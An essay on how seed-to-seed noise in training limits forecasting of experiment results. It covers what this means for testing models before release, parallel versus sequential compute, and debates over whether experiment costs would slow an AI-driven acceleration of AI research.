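Someone about to release a model needs to know whether that particular model has a dangerous ability or a fault. The average across runs of its training recipe isn't enough, because models with nearly equal scores can refuse different harmful requests. This noise prevents anyone from forecasting the answer before the run.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 percent of the variance in how well fine-tuned models handled new cases. The variation remained when 266 pretraining seeds were compared at nearly the same loss. Good starting weights and good data orders also couldn't be identified separately. A seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with how its starting weights did under other data orders, and 0.02 with how its data order did with other starting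 weights.

The pretraining seed accounts for nearly all the variance, so someone who has the pretrained model can learn most of the answer by fine-tuning it once. Watching a run in progress may help less. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that no forecaster, whether a language model or a statistical method, reliably predicted failure from the first 20 percent of a run.

But this doesn't show that researchers must run the experiment repeatedly. Another run of the recipe produces another model, which may have other faults. Repeated training measures how often the recipe produces a given fault, but to learn about the model they plan to release, developers need to test that model more thoroughly.

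### Finding something nobody expected

A forecast covers only the outcomes that someone thought to ask about. A forecaster asked to predict the Greek models' scores might have estimated the average well, but that estimate wouldn't have shown that one model would often leave out the requested answer line. Someone had to look at the answers to notice the omission.

Researchers would need to run experiments even without noise. If every run of a recipe gave exactly the same result, a predicted score still wouldn't reveal an unsuspected mechanism behind it. A sufficiently good forecaster might describe the mechanism without being asked, but researchers would still need observations to check the description.

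Variation can also help with discovery. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four attempts by an AI agent at each of several scientific problems. Gains from ordinary engineering were similar in every attempt. On one problem, PFDelta, the largest gains depended on a non-obvious reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four attempts. If each attempt has a one-half chance of finding it, four attempts will find it at least once about 94 percent of the time. This variation is in the agent's research rather than in training, but it gives researchers a reason to repeat attempts and study the best one, rather than the average as they would when comparing recipes.

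In *TasteVal*, none of 540 submissions by AI systems contained a main component that was new to the literature. This result is consistent with current systems gaining more from choosing and combining known methods than from finding new ones, but it doesn't show how many new ideas more runs would have produced.

### Computing power and elapsed time

Repeats of one training recipe don't depend on each other, so researchers can run them at the same time. Sixteen repeats of a one-day experiment take one day if enough chips are free. The repeats use sixteen times as much computing power as a single run, and they delay other work if the chips were already busy.

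A single long run is different because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. More chips can speed up each step to some extent, but the steps must still run in order. A series of experiments has the same limit if each depends on the result of the one before. *TasteVal* makes this point about its own budget, which allowed one experiment at a time. Researchers can learn from more rounds of results if the project is longer, but a larger cluster only adds experiments to each round.

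A forecast that replaces some repeats of an experiment mostly saves computing power, because the repeats can run at the same time. A forecast that lets researchers skip a step in a series also saves the days or weeks that the step would have taken. If a project needs ten one-week experiments in a row and forecasts can settle four of them, the project takes six weeks instead of ten, however many repeats the other six experiments need.

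Saving computing power can also make experiments slower. The agents in *AutoScientists* start a second run only after seeing a doubtful first result, so an experiment that needs a second run takes twice as long as it would if both runs started together.

In the transcripts reviewed for *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed, yet its estimated efficiency was 1.7 times that of the best experts, though the uncertainty range includes equal efficiency. The tasks were designed to have low-noise scoring, so skipping repeats could do much more harm on noisier tasks.

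### Whether experiments limit the speed of AI research

The same questions come up in a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could dramatically accelerate progress, often called an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list four things that could slow it down, including the computing power that experiments need and the time that long training runs take, currently three months or more in some cases. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that direct evidence on time is lacking.

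Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In a version of their model where experiments must grow with the largest training runs, extra research labor could hardly make up for a lack of computing power. They conclude that computing power would be a much weaker limit if researchers could extrapolate from small experiments.

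Researchers disagree about whether the results of experiments can be forecast. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, reports that some new algorithms work in large models but not in small ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether improvements carry over to larger models as a key point of disagreement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses a different limit, that adding parallel workers can speed up research only so far.

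In its note on compute bottlenecks, Forethought expects researchers to get around much of the limit on computing power by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping them early. It adds that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen over the past decade. Forethought argues that progress should have slowed if it depended on such experiments.

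Forethought adds that an unlimited number of AI researchers could in principle do a network's arithmetic in their heads, so thought could fully replace computing power. It admits that this isn't feasible. Doing the arithmetic mentally would also still amount to running the experiment, including its random draws.

Chan and colleagues don't include seed noise among their four obstacles, and Forethought's note doesn't discuss it. Seed noise could strengthen the sceptic's case, because if the remaining improvements are half as large, confirming each one takes four times as many runs. Even if more efficient algorithms halved the compute needed per run, confirming an improvement would still take twice as much compute as before.

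Those who expect forecasts to relax the limit can reply that progress doesn't require certainty about every change. Choosing wrongly between two similar recipes does little harm, and forecasts become more useful relative to single runs as noise increases. Repeating runs also adds little to elapsed time. On this view, noise means experiments need more runs, but it doesn't make any particular experiment unavoidable.

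The reply seems stronger for changes that researchers can test in small models with little compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that efficiency gains could also shorten long training runs, but developers might use the gains to train more capable models instead.

### Runs that happen only once

The largest training runs are the hardest case because nobody repeats them. At the price given earlier for Olmo 3, sixteen complete repeats would cost $44 million, and the largest commercial models cost far more. Even at academic scale, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes repeating its experiments at every model size as too expensive. It used three seeds at a small size, where its new design lowered the loss by 0.0495 nats (p < 0.001). For the larger models, readers have to assume that the noise is similarly small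 compared with the effect.

A forecast for a large run usually extends a trend from smaller ones. A single result is a poor test of that forecast because, without repeats, the standard deviation across seeds (σ) at that size is unknown. Suppose the forecast loss is 2.000 nats and the run ends at 2.010. If σ is 0.004, the miss is 2.5 standard deviations and the forecast was probably wrong. If σ is 0.010, the miss is one standard deviation, which is ordinary.

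A laboratory can't train several very large models to the end and then choose a recipe, so it has to run small experiments and predict how their results will carry over to a larger model. Errors in that prediction may matter more than seed noise, because an improvement seen in small models can disappear entirely in a larger one.

The laboratory still has to do the large run, mainly because it wants the model. Developers can find out what the model can do by testing it, without repeating the training run. They would need repeat runs to learn whether a new ability came from a change in the recipe or from luck, and whether the next model trained the same way would have it.
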